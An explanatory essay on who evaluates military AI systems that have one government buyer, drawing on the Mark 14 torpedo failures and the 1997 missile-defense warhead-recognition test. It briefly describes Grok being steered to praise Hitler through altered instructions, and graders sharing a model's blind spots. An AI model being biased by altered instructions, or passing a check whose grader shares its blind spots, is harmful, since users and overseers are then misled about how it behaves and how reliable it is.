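# Who Evaluates AI Capabilities That Only One Government Customer Needs

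## Why some AI capabilities have only one customer

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how it performs and judging whether it performs well enough for its intended use. People in defense call these test and evaluation. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, many people do both without anyone organizing them. Customers compare products before they buy, competitors point out each other's weaknesses, academics publish their findings, and users complain when something breaks.

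A few AI systems have only one possible buyer. Software that plans air strikes, for example, has no civilian market, so its only buyer is a government with an air force. Such a system is a single-customer capability, and economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. The buyer often keeps the system secret, so outsiders can't test it, but someone still has to find out whether it works. The US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since September 2025, faced this problem with torpedoes, rockets and nuclear warheads decades before it faced it with AI.

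### Three kinds of system

How much free testing a military AI system gets depends mostly on where it came from.

Sometimes the government buys a commercial model unmodified. Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to the public and to the Department of Defense on the same day, May 19, 2026. Joshua Marcuse recounts this in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. If the public finds a fault in an unmodified model, the military's copy very likely has it too.

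An adapted model is a commercial model altered or configured for one government customer, such as Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for classified networks. Only some of the public evidence about the commercial model applies to the adapted one, and outsiders can't tell which evidence applies because they don't know what changed.

Some companies build a system from the start for a military task. Smack Technologies, a Texas startup whose founders include veterans of Marine Corps special operations, makes Omega. *Smack Technologies raises $61m as the Pentagon's hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (Dina, 2026) describes it as software for deciding what to strike, with what, and in what order. It produces targeting options within minutes and repairs a disrupted plan in seconds, where staff officers might need hours. In October 2026 the company got an agreement worth up to $7.5 million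 to prototype Omega with US Special Operations Command, according to *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (Vincent, 2026). Andy Markoff, the chief executive, told Vincent that Omega runs on many small, specialized models that combine classical planning algorithms with deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error against a reward. He said outside language models play a narrow part. This account of how Omega works comes from Markoff, who sells the product, and outsiders have little to check it against.

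The boundaries between the three kinds are not sharp. Sherman Williams, who invests in defense startups, says in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* that the new military AI firms "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI". He says they make open-source models usable in classified settings, which is a form of adaptation. There is also sometimes more than one customer. When Smack Technologies announced a $32 million funding round in March 2026, it listed America's allies and partners as customers alongside the Department of Defense.

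The Army, Navy and Air Force don't count as separate buyers, though they once came closer to it. Acquisition Talk's *Monopsony, bailouts, and regulations* (2019) points out that in the 1940s and 1950s the Navy's bureaus and the Army's technical services had enough autonomy to compete, and two Navy bureaus were rivals in building missiles. Central planning of defense budgets ended most of this competition. So monopsony is partly a result of how a government organizes itself, although rival services would still share the same secrecy rules.

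### What a market adds to testing

In an ordinary market, a product's flaws have many chances to surface, though plenty of bad products still survive. Each buyer runs its own trial, so one buyer's bad judgment doesn't decide the matter for everyone. Large numbers of users run into faults that no test plan covered. Competitors have a financial incentive to find flaws, and academics can publish without the seller's permission.

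The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that leading companies run continuous cycles of design and testing and involve users throughout. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that most Pentagon weapons spending goes through programs whose rules largely lack these practices.

When an AI capability has only one buyer, no other customer can give an independent second opinion. Secrecy also excludes academics and nearly all the users who could otherwise evaluate it. Competitors may exist, but they can't examine another company's classified product.

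Another, less obvious loss comes from the buyer's role in design. Elmer Staats, then the head of GAO, told a Senate hearing in 1969 that in weapons buying the buyer is the whole market and also "takes the initiative in design" (quoted in Acquisition Talk). Unlike a family judging a new car, a military service that wrote the specification is judging its own idea as well as the contractor's work.

One remedy is to create the missing comparison. The Commission on Government Procurement (1972), which Congress set up, wanted contractors to propose competing designs and demonstrate the actual systems to determine which approach succeeded. This works as long as the government is willing to pay for more than one design.

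### Why buyer and seller can both want a pass

The classic study of this market is *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), in which the Harvard researchers Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer compiled case histories of 12 weapons programs and seven commercial developments. Their central finding, according to the National Academies' *A Review of Selected Reports on Defense Acquisition and Management*, was that nobody could accurately predict a new weapon's cost, schedule or quality, and that individual programs were enormously expensive. The government therefore joined in management decisions that sellers elsewhere make alone. Peck and Scherer complained, in a passage quoted in Driessnack's *Unique Transaction Costs in Defense Market(s)* (2005), that people still used "buyer" and "seller" as though the words meant what they mean in a market. As a result of this arrangement, the buyer has been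 involved in managing the program for years by the time it evaluates the product.

The economist Oliver Williamson, drawing on Peck and Scherer's work, described the incentives more explicitly in *The Economics of Defense Contracting* (1967). A contractor has reason to underestimate costs to win a contract, and the military service has reason to accept the low estimate because it makes the program easier to get through the budget process. Williamson calls this "a substantial identity of interest". He adds that both sides benefit from uncertainty about what a project should have cost, because nobody can then prove that money was wasted.

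Williamson's model gives some reason to doubt that the government can fix this by paying for results, because once payment depends on a measurement, the parties start bargaining over what the result is measured against. A contractor's profit is its target fee plus *a* × (target cost − actual cost), where *a* is the share of any saving or overrun that falls on the contractor. Under the old cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts *a* was zero, so overruns cost the contractor nothing. Suppose *a* is 0.2, the target is $100 million and the work really costs $110 million. The contractor then earns $2 million less than its target fee. It can avoid that loss by working more cheaply, or it can negotiate a target of $120 million at the outset and earn $2 million more than its target fee for identical work.

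Williamson was writing about costs, but the reasoning seems to apply fairly directly to test scores. A favorable result keeps the contractor's revenue coming and helps the program office, the government team that manages a system's development and whose superiors judge it on cost and schedule. Both have reason to prefer an easy test or a lenient definition of failure. GAO found in 2025 that weapons programs regularly start from optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in testing. When the tests then expose problems, costs rise and schedules slip, so testers often deliver bad news.

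None of this requires dishonesty, and soldiers push the other way because they want equipment that works. But the soldiers who depend on the equipment are mostly not the officials who approve it, and they may use it years after it is approved. Driessnack also warns against judging defense buying against an idealized market. On the view he adopts, an arrangement is inefficient only if someone can describe a better one that could actually happen.

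Frederick Moore of the RAND Corporation thought the government lacked the skills and resources to evaluate contractors' proposals, and so relied on the contractors' own information. Williamson, another economist, wasn't persuaded, because most buyers know less than sellers. He thought it mattered more that civil servants get little reward for being tough and may earn contempt for it. Moore's view implies that the government should hire better engineers to do the testing, but if Williamson was right, they will change little until somebody rewards them for unwelcome findings.

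Peck and Scherer's only specific policy proposal bears on both problems. They wanted a first-rate organization for gathering and analyzing data in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, above the individual services. Sixty years later, *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* (Smith, 2022) concludes that reforms in many countries rarely solve the problem, partly because of the incentives of the institutions involved.

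### Who could do the testing

Military testing comes in two main types. Contractors and the government both do developmental testing during design, to find faults while there is still time to fix them. In operational testing, the government checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions, before full production or deployment. For strike-planning software, a developmental test might check that it never sends one aircraft to two places at once. An operational test would have a tired headquarters staff use the software during an exercise, with some of their communications cut, to see whether it improves their plans.

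Several kinds of evaluator could run or review these tests. The contractor knows the system best and already has the data, but it gets paid if the system passes. A government laboratory, which the agency owns and staffs, may know nearly as much, but its independence is doubtful if it designed the system. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which is privately run but government-sponsored, gets special access to government and contractor data and accepts limits on commercial work. An independent test office sits within the government but outside the program office. The Pentagon's is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983. An agency can also give outside reviewers, such as university scientists, security clearances to examine secret work.

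Five questions help in judging any of these arrangements, whether the system is a torpedo or a language model:

1. Did the evaluator have access to the real system and the data behind it?
2. Did the evaluator have the competence to understand what it saw?
3. Was the evaluator independent of the people who would gain from a pass?
4. Did the evaluator have the power to stop the system, or only to write a memo about it?
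5. Would a wrong verdict have come to light?

Even an independent reviewer can't do much with only the contractor's slides. Whether anyone discovers that a verdict was wrong depends less on the evaluator than on how people use the system. If a tool for ordering spare parts is bad, someone notices when the parts don't arrive. But a bad tool for planning a war between major powers could stay in use for twenty years without a recorded failure if no such war occurs.

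### How little a few clean trials prove

Even a skilled and honest evaluator may have very little evidence, because realistic military trials are expensive and real use is rare.

Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, so the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*^*n*. If all *n* trials succeed, the 95% lower bound on reliability is the value of *p* at which that result would occur only 5% of the time. Solving *p*^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

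Ten successes in ten trials show, with 95% confidence, only that a system is at least about 74% reliable, so they can't rule out a system that fails one time in four. A system that fails one time in ten would get through ten trials without a failure about 35% of the time. Supporting a claim of 95% reliability takes 59 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of 99% takes 299. If one trial fails, the 95% claim requires 93 trials in total.

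All of this assumes that the trials resemble real use, and for military AI that is the weakest assumption. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside the range of their training data, and that tests must therefore reflect how unpredictable war is. The claim about neural networks is probably too strong for today's models, but the weaker point that success in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee success in strange ones is enough here. Markoff told Defense One that "There is no training set for World War Three". He was explaining why his company relies on the judgment of people with combat experience, but the same lack of data means there is no test set for such a war.

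The trials must also be independent, and ten runs of one exercise scenario are closer to one trial than to ten. They must test the same system, too. Markoff told Vincent that Smack can retrain one of its small models and quickly send out a vetted update. This helps fix faults but complicates counting trials, because some of the earlier successes came from software that has since been replaced. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a failure. It is easy to tell whether a torpedo exploded, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a strike plan was any good.

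### Does the military need its own models?

Capabilities with only one customer may be a shrinking part of the field, because commercial models now do much of what militaries want and have already undergone extensive public testing. Marcuse reports for CNAS that GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's internal platform for generative AI, had 1.7 million active users within roughly six months. He argues that the government can now get the same product as everyone else at the same time, and that suppliers should reconsider keeping separate versions for it. Marcuse has an interest in that conclusion, since he is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, which helped build the platform, but the user numbers still lend it some support. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how the department also announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to put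 their AI on classified networks.

The startups answer that widespread use for office work is weak evidence that a model will perform well in combat. In March 2026 Markoff told Defense One that models like Claude couldn't do the detailed calculations of time and space that a large strike requires. Such claims go out of date quickly, and newer general models may already be able to do those calculations. The complaint about connectivity is stronger, because the largest models run in data centers and an enemy can cut the connection to them. Williams argues that a model 85% as capable is more useful if troops can still reach it.

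In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than purpose-built military ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that a commercial model gives an adversary many openings because many people have a hand in its development. The military can't trace everything that went into the model, so it can't offer the security guarantees it normally demands of its systems. The paper cites the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". It suggests that governments might do better to keep military models separate.

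Khlaaf's example of the danger is Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. She argues that if a company can bias a model that easily, an enemy might be able to as well. She's right that this should worry a military customer. But the example also supports the other side, because Grok was public and its users spread the evidence at once. Only cleared users could have noticed a similar change to a secret model, and they might have missed a subtler one.

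So the two camps are partly arguing for different advantages. The public tests commercial models widely, but military customers can't say exactly what is in them. A purpose-built model can have every dataset on record. If Khlaaf is right that governments should prefer this kind, they will need evaluators good enough to make up for the lack of public testing.

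## The Mark 14 torpedo and the laboratory that tested its own design

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It had three serious faults, and the Navy took until September 1943 to find and fix them all. The Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the Mark 14. The station was a laboratory and factory owned by the Bureau of Ordnance, which was in charge of the Navy's weapons. From 1923 until about 1939 it was also the country's only source of torpedoes, so it had no rival with a reason to look for mistakes.

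The Bureau's official historians didn't spare it. In *Torpedoes*, their chapter on the subject, they call its peacetime evaluation "almost invariably inadequate".

### Why Newport blew up so few torpedoes

A torpedo cost about $10,000. Frederick Milford, in a history for the Naval Submarine League, says this was roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, at a time when the Navy's entire annual budget was less than $350 million. Newport therefore wanted to recover its test torpedoes. It replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid, which the torpedo expelled at the end of its run so that it would float. In fleet practice, crews set torpedoes to pass underneath the target ship to avoid damaging either one. These shots didn't test whether the warhead would explode, and nobody checked how far under the ship the torpedo had gone.

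Secrecy made things worse for one component, the Mark 6 magnetic exploder. Warships had grown thick protection along their sides, so in 1922 Newport began work on a device that would sense a ship's steel and set off the warhead beneath the unprotected keel. The Bureau feared that enemies would find a countermeasure, so it gave the fleet the Mark 5, a lookalike without the magnetic part, and didn't tell them the real one existed. It issued the first few Mark 6 exploders only in the summer of 1941. By the outbreak of the war, Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders.

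Torpedoes were also scarce. By January 1938 Newport had more than $29 million of unfilled orders, and once the war began, every torpedo fired at a test target left one fewer to use against the enemy.

### Two shots in 1926

The magnetic exploder had a live trial on May 8, 1926, against the hulk of an old submarine, the L-8. According to *Torpedoes*, the first shot sank it. The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which draws on photographs of the trial, describes two shots: one passed under the keel without exploding, and the other broke the submarine's back. If that is right, the official account omits the failed shot, which was half the data.

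The trial showed that the idea could work, but not how often, since one success in two shots is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 97%. It also didn't test the Mark 14, whose design Newport began only in 1931. Newport never fired another live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a ship before the war.

The cruiser USS Indianapolis also fired about a hundred test shots near the equator, with cameras and a small charge in place of the warhead. This was a serious attempt at realism, though it tested the sensor without the rest of the weapon. The head of the Navy offered the Bureau an old destroyer as a target, but the Bureau declined. He had banned live warheads and wanted the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if a torpedo sank it by accident.

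In 1939 Newport reported that some exploders were going off early for no known reason. The Bureau sent a physicist, who found four causes in about a week and warned that Newport's engineers weren't testing the device properly. A competent outsider with access had quickly found the right answer, but the corrections the Bureau ordered proved inadequate, and the physicist had no power to insist on better ones.

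### The torpedo that ran too deep

A torpedo of this period held its depth by measuring water pressure through an opening in its hull. The reading is accurate when the torpedo is at rest, but when it moves, the flow along the hull changes the pressure in proportion to the square of the speed. Newport had moved the depth gear toward the tail, where the flow lowers the pressure. The gear therefore registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting.

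The flow of water past the torpedo can cause a large depth error. According to Milford, the oncoming water at 30 knots adds pressure at the nose equal to 39 feet of extra depth, which scales to about 92 feet at the Mark 14's 46 knots. If the pressure at the opening were too low by a tenth of that, the torpedo would run 9 feet too deep.

Newport should have caught this, because it measured the depth of its test runs. But its depth recorder also worked by pressure and sat where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount, so the two instruments agreed because they shared an error. The recorder passed calibration because the water in a calibration tank stands still. (An AI developer could make the same mistake by grading a model with a second model that has the same blind spots.) Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as a separate check, but when the results differed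 from the recorder's, it trusted the recorder.

Meanwhile, the Bureau had kept adding explosive to the warhead without making the exercise head heavier to match. This made live torpedoes heavier in the nose than the ones Newport tested, so they ran even deeper.

In 1938 destroyers practicing off Coronado, California, found that half their torpedoes malfunctioned, and many came up with mud on their noses from a seabed 90 feet down. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In October 1941 Newport's own tests suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. Newport repeated the tests early in 1942, on a direct order from Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, and got the same result. The Bureau told the whole submarine force about the error at the end of April.

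Crews had been discovering the torpedo's faults for themselves. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* reports that on December 24, 1941, USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four ships, the last four from a textbook position, and hit nothing.

### Lockwood's fishing net

In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the American submarines in Western Australia, had a large fishing net strung across the bay at Albany. The crew of USS Skipjack prepared three unarmed torpedoes to weigh the same as live ones and fired them through the net. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that two torpedoes set for 10 feet tore through at 25 and 18 feet, and one set for zero went through at 11 feet. On average they ran about 11 feet too deep, nearly three times Newport's figure.

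The Bureau blamed the results on procedural errors and, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, suggested that Lockwood save his scarce torpedoes. It had reasonable grounds to question the net tests. A net slants in a current, which makes a hole measured along it seem deeper than the torpedo ran. Three shots were also very few, and their errors ranged from 8 to 15 feet. But for slant alone to explain the results, the net would have had to stream out more than 60 degrees from the vertical for the first shot and float flat on the surface for the third.

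Lockwood changed the procedure and tried again. On July 18 USS Saury fired five torpedoes at the net, and all ran deep. Admiral Ernest King, by then the head of the Navy, intervened, and on August 1 the Bureau told the fleet that the Mark 14 ran 10 feet deeper than set. Submarines had fired about 800 of them in combat before Lockwood's net tests.

Once someone had measured the fault, captains easily worked around it by subtracting 10 feet from the depth setting until the Bureau could supply a repair.

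### The exploder that went off early

With the depth corrected, torpedoes started exploding before they reached the ship. The Mark 6 contained a coil, and as the torpedo neared a steel hull, the ship's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field produced a voltage in it. Vacuum tubes amplified this voltage until it released the firing pin. The coil responded to how fast the horizontal part of the field changed. Where the Earth's field points steeply downward, as at Newport, that change is fastest almost directly under the keel, where the warhead should explode. Closer to the equator, the field is flatter and the coil works much less well.

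The depth fault had hidden all this. The Bureau advised captains to aim 10 feet below the enemy's keel, and the unknown error sent many torpedoes deeper still, too far down to sense the ship. Sometimes the faults canceled out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side would run too deep and pass underneath, where the magnetic part would set it off, so part of the exploder's good record came from shots that had missed their intended target point.

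Nobody could count the premature explosions reliably, because through a periscope a blast 50 feet short of a ship looks much like a hit. Submariners estimated that about 10% of shots exploded early. The Bureau, working from combat reports, estimated no more than 2%. It ordered a redesign and issued settings for different magnetic latitudes. It also suggested arming the exploder after 700 yards instead of 450, but the Pacific commanders refused.

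Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered the magnetic part switched off in the summer of 1943. *Torpedoes* dates the order to July 24 and Milford to June 24. Admiral Ralph Christie, whose submarines operated from Australia, left it on for months longer. Users aren't automatically neutral, and Christie had helped develop the exploder and feared the idea would die if everyone gave up on it. He had a point, since the Bureau soon produced better versions and the fleet never tried them in the northern waters that suited them best.

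### Duds

Torpedoes now had to explode on contact, and many failed to. On impact, a spring drove the Mark 6 exploder's firing pin across the torpedo's line of travel. In a square hit at high speed, the shock jammed the pin or bent its guides. The same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but the Mark 14 ran at 46.3 knots. The forces, which grow with the square of the speed, were about 1.9 times as large. Newport had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the problem returned with faster torpedoes.

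The duds were also hard to detect in the fleet's own statistics, because combat produced plenty of data but nearly all of it was ambiguous. In mid-1943 the Pacific submarine command reported only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Some captains hit with more than 60% of their shots and others, using the same equipment, with fewer than 10%, so the Bureau had reason to suspect the captains.

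On July 24, 1943, USS Tinosa carried out something close to a controlled experiment on the Mark 14. Her captain, Dan Daspit, attacked the Tonan Maru No. 3, which the Submarine Force Museum describes as the Japanese fleet's largest tanker. His first two salvos crippled the ship, and he kept firing as it lay still. He counted 12 hits from 15 torpedoes, but none exploded after the first two salvos. HistoryNet credits him with methodically ruling out every cause except the torpedo. He took one unfired torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where examiners found it in good condition. *Torpedoes* suggests that the episode exaggerated the problem, which is plausible because a motionless ship is easy to hit squarely and square hits were the ones that failed.

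Lockwood, by now in command at Pearl Harbor, wanted to see the fault happen. Starting on August 31, his men fired live torpedoes at the cliffs of the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. The third was a dud. They took it apart, at some risk, and found the damage. They then filled warheads with sand and dropped them 90 feet from a crane onto steel plates. The warheads landed at about 45 knots, so the drops reproduced a full-speed square hit at almost no cost. The exploder failed in seven drops out of ten.

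Seven failures in ten drops were strong evidence that the device was unreliable. A device that worked 95% of the time would fail seven or more times in less than one in ten million such tests. Ten successful drops, however, would have proved little about its reliability. Glancing hits failed about half as often, so for a few weeks the best advice for a captain with a perfect shot was to change the angle so that the torpedo struck a glancing blow.

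This time the Bureau moved quickly. During Lockwood's tests, the Bureau fired torpedoes at armor plates hanging in Chesapeake Bay and found the same fault. It wanted a stronger spring and the submariners wanted a lighter pin, and it adopted both.

### Was it money, secrecy or monopoly?

A shortage of money doesn't fully explain the lack of testing, though Milford thinks it probably mattered a good deal for the depth and contact faults. Newport spent $9.3 million in 1937, and blowing up ten torpedoes would have cost about 1% of that. The most informative tests of the war needed a fishing net and a crane. Budget cuts affected the magnetic exploder less than the Navy's other underwater weapons, yet the Navy took it to war after two live shots. In 1943 Blandy wrote to Newport that, even on peacetime funds, much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago". He ordered that the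 Navy adopt no torpedo device until someone had tested it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

Secrecy explains more about the magnetic exploder, because the fleet couldn't complain about a device it didn't know existed. It explains little about the other two faults, because the fleet had been firing these torpedoes in practice for years and the Mark 5 lookalike contained the same contact mechanism. Secret work could also be shared with outsiders. In 1937 the Naval Research Laboratory, another government laboratory, shared everything it knew about radar with the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Bureau itself brought in three companies to help with its secret equipment for aiming naval guns.

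The remaining explanation, monopoly, is the best of the three, though it needs narrowing. Milford complains that nobody outside Newport was thinking about torpedoes or asking hard questions about the design, but the destroyer crews of 1938 and the physicist of 1939 did ask hard questions, and the physicist got some answers. The Bureau and Newport, however, decided which evidence counted, and they preferred Newport's own instruments and procedures. Their control lasted until King, who outranked the Bureau, ended it.

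*Damn the torpedoes*, a Montana State University study, draws on sociologists of risky technology to argue that the Navy's denial was inevitable with such a complex weapon. This seems too fatalistic, because checking how deep a torpedo runs is not complicated, even though the magnetic exploder was.

### Germany had the same faults

German torpedoes also ran too deep, carried a magnetic exploder that nobody had properly tested, and had a contact exploder that failed at certain angles. Milford adds that the German navy's torpedo establishment responded to complaints much as the American one did. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, called the early German testing methods "criminal", according to another article for the Naval Submarine League. Wright (2010) argues in *Wolves Without Teeth* that the failures significantly slowed Germany's Atlantic campaign and may have given the Allies time.

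The German parallel counts against explanations that depend on Newport's personalities or on Congress. It can't settle whether monopoly was to blame, because the German navy's specialists were also defending their own work. The clearest difference afterward was that a German court-martial convicted four senior officers, while early blame in the American case usually fell on submarine captains. Punishing officers may well make the next laboratory more careful, but the convictions came too late to improve these torpedoes.

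According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Japan responded to thicker hull protection by building a bigger, faster contact torpedo with a huge warhead. This design had no magnetic exploder, so it avoided one of the three faults.

### The case for government laboratories

Nobody at Newport stood to make a sale if the Mark 14 passed. The official historians attributed the Bureau's stubbornness to "misplaced confidence in its own past work", a less serious fault than a cover-up but one with much the same results. A government laboratory helpfully removes the profit motive, but its engineers can still be proud of a design, and they still have to tell their superiors when it fails.

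Private industry wasn't obviously the better choice. *Torpedoes and the gun club* (1991) describes how the Bureau turned to civilian manufacturers after its existing structure failed to supply adequate torpedoes. A subsidiary of the American Can Company ran the new plant at Forest Park, Illinois, which made destroyer torpedoes that consistently ran at the wrong depth. Later ones had zinc plating that corroded and clogged their water strainers. The plant started slowly partly because much of Newport's knowledge existed only in memory or in some foreman's notebook.

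Lasting expertise is the other main argument for a government laboratory. A contractor's team may break up when the contract ends, while Newport's stayed together for decades, and the Mark 14 that eventually resulted remained in service until 1980. But expertise can also become narrow. The theory of water flow that explained the depth error was available in the 1930s, but Milford thinks most torpedo designers probably didn't know it. Experience is also easy to lose. In 1944 the California Institute of Technology greatly improved the Navy's aircraft torpedo by fitting a ring around its tail, though Newport had developed an almost identical ring in 1871.

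The Mark 14 is therefore a weak argument for abolishing such laboratories, but a much stronger one for having someone else test their work, with the authority to make them respond to the results. The submariners eventually got both independent testing and a way to force a response, but only because they could complain about hundreds of failed shots during the war.

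## Warhead-recognition software judged on the contractor's data

A country may never have to use its defense against nuclear missiles, so almost everything it learns about the system comes from tests. A test in June 1997 started a dispute over whether warhead-recognition software had worked. The dispute ran for years and drew in two contractors, a consulting firm, scientists from three federally funded laboratories and GAO, but none of them settled the question.

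The test was Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), part of the National Missile Defense program. The Department of Defense wanted a "kill vehicle", a small craft that would destroy an incoming warhead above the atmosphere by crashing into it. An enemy missile can release decoys along with its warhead, and with no air to slow the lighter objects, even a balloon travels as fast as the warhead. The kill vehicle therefore has to tell the warhead from the decoys. Boeing and Raytheon were competing to build it, and TRW, a Boeing subcontractor, wrote the recognition software for Boeing's version.

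Most of the public record comes from two reports, both titled *Missile Defense*, that GAO released on the same day in February 2002. One examines the allegations of a former TRW engineer, and the other examines those of a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### How the software picked a target

The sensor was an array of silicon detectors that measured the infrared radiation from each object and turned it into a stream of numbers. TRW's software extracted key characteristics, called "features", from each object's signal. It compared them with reference data, the features that a warhead or a given kind of decoy should show at that point in the flight, and then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW produced the reference data by running 1,000 simulations.

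The method depends heavily on the predictions. If an enemy's decoys look different from what TRW expected, or a balloon only half inflates, the software compares a real signal with the wrong description.

IFT-1A tested only part of this. A rocket carried the sensor into space to look at nine objects: a mock warhead, five balloons and three lightweight replicas. The test didn't include an intercept attempt, and the recognition software stayed on the ground. Boeing processed the recorded signals after the flight and passed them to TRW. Automatic tracking wasn't ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand. The contractors told GAO that the original plan didn't include a recognition test. Program officials added one just before the flight because they saw an excellent opportunity.

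### A noisy sensor and a third of the signals

On August 13, 1997, the contractors reported that the software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. Nine days later, a longer report called the sensor's performance "excellent", though the body of the report noted that the sensor hadn't cooled to the intended temperature, its power supply created electrical noise, and it kept detecting objects that weren't there. False alarms exceeded Boeing's own limit by more than 200 to 1. When GAO asked how this could be excellent, Boeing said it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data in those conditions.

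Some of these faults mattered less than they sound. GAO hired sensor experts at Utah State University, who found that the warm detectors cut the detection range by only about 7%, and that the power supply caused most of the false alarms. But the experts didn't study recognition, which depends on how accurately the sensor measures each object's radiation. The sensor met Boeing's requirement for precision in one infrared band and missed it in another, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory found large errors in its measurements. Boeing had known about several problems before the flight and had decided not to judge the sensor by most of its requirements.

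The last limitation the contractors disclosed in writing, on April 1, 1998, was the most important. TRW had used only about a third of the signals from the flight. Most of the excluded signals came from the early part, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the sensor kept losing the objects. TRW said its available software couldn't process the full set in time for the 60-day report. Program officials told GAO that the contractors had explained all this orally in late August 1997, but nobody could produce a record of the conversation. The officials who heard the explanation didn't pass it on to the rest of the Department of Defense.

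### The engineer's lawsuit

TRW was already being sued by Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer it had hired in September 1995. She had helped to evaluate a planned addition to the software, the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor. (A Kalman filter estimates a changing quantity, such as an object's position, from a series of noisy measurements.) In February 1996 she told TRW that the filter couldn't extract the features it was meant to, and demanded that the company inform the Department of Defense. TRW fired her in March. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and share in any money recovered. She later extended the suit to the basic software and to the reports on IFT-1A.

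She also alleged that TRW left out the last few seconds of the flight because the software was choosing a decoy. A later review team said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that several seconds from before that point were also missing. Boeing said the data were left out because the images had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects, which wouldn't happen with a kill vehicle heading straight for its target. GAO couldn't confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred data. When the contractors analyzed several more seconds for their April 1998 report, a decoy began to rise in the rankings, although the warhead still ranked first. GAO couldn't tell whether the data still missing would have changed the order.

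The contractors had mentioned a climbing object in a December 1997 briefing, along with TRW's remedy. TRW had changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new predictions the software gave more weight to the warhead and selected it. Engineers routinely adjust models to fit new data, but once TRW had adjusted its predictions to this flight, the flight could no longer serve as an independent test of them. An independent test would have required another flight or test data withheld from TRW.

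Even taken at face value, the result comes from a single flight, and a program that picked among the nine objects at random would have chosen the warhead 11% of the time. The close match between signals and predictions is some further evidence, but it is weak if the developer chose which signals to match.

### Two weeks of work that nobody did

Boeing, which was responsible for supervising TRW, told GAO that it only had to check that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable, not that they were valid. The program office described its own role as "insight" rather than oversight. It had an engineer at Boeing who couldn't give the contractors technical direction, and it paid a consulting firm, Nichols Research, to attend meetings and read reports. Competition gives a single buyer something to compare, but here it was also part of the reason the office kept its distance. Boeing and Raytheon were still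 competing, and the office didn't want to help one more than the other.

When Nichols evaluated the basic software in 1997, it obtained the source code, read it line by line, and reproduced TRW's results on 13 test cases. It then added 35 simulated cases of its own. The software met Boeing's requirement in 45 of the 48 cases.

Nichols warned that these were easy conditions. The simulated decoys were the simple kinds that the Department of Defense expected from "nations of concern" before 2010, and none of the cases was as complex as the group of objects in IFT-1A. The software also received perfect reference data, which described in advance how every object would look.

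Nichols had also planned to run the software on the real signals from the flight, which was probably the best chance anyone had to check TRW's claim independently. It had already verified the code and held the raw data, and its engineers told GAO that the job would take two weeks once they received some missing information. Nichols never ran the test, citing limited resources.

Nichols studied Schwartz's filter twice. In 1996 the program office was limiting contact with the contractors, so Nichols built its own version from documents. It concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software, which was broadly Schwartz's complaint. In 1998 Nichols could talk to TRW's engineers, and it learned that part of its version differed from theirs. The corrected version performed well against simple threats, though Nichols's engineers admitted that they didn't fully understand why. By then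 the question was less urgent, because TRW had dropped the filter in October 1996. The kill vehicle's onboard computer didn't have the speed or memory to run it.

### Five scientists with the same data

The Department of Justice asked the Pentagon's criminal investigators to look into Schwartz's claims so it could decide whether to join her suit. The lead investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it was helping to run, so in 1998 the program office turned to the Phase One Engineering Team, an advisory group that draws its scientists from FFRDCs. The group's director chose two people from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation.

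The program office asked for an answer within two months, using the data available, but the work took about eight. The scientists wrote their own version of the software's critical functions, but they tested it on the same third of the signal data that TRW had used, which Boeing had processed and TRW had processed further. For reference data, they used the results of 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. TRW's engineers said that using fewer simulations only reduced confidence in the reference data from 98% to about 96%. Those figures measure the effect of the smaller sample, not whether TRW's simulations were right.

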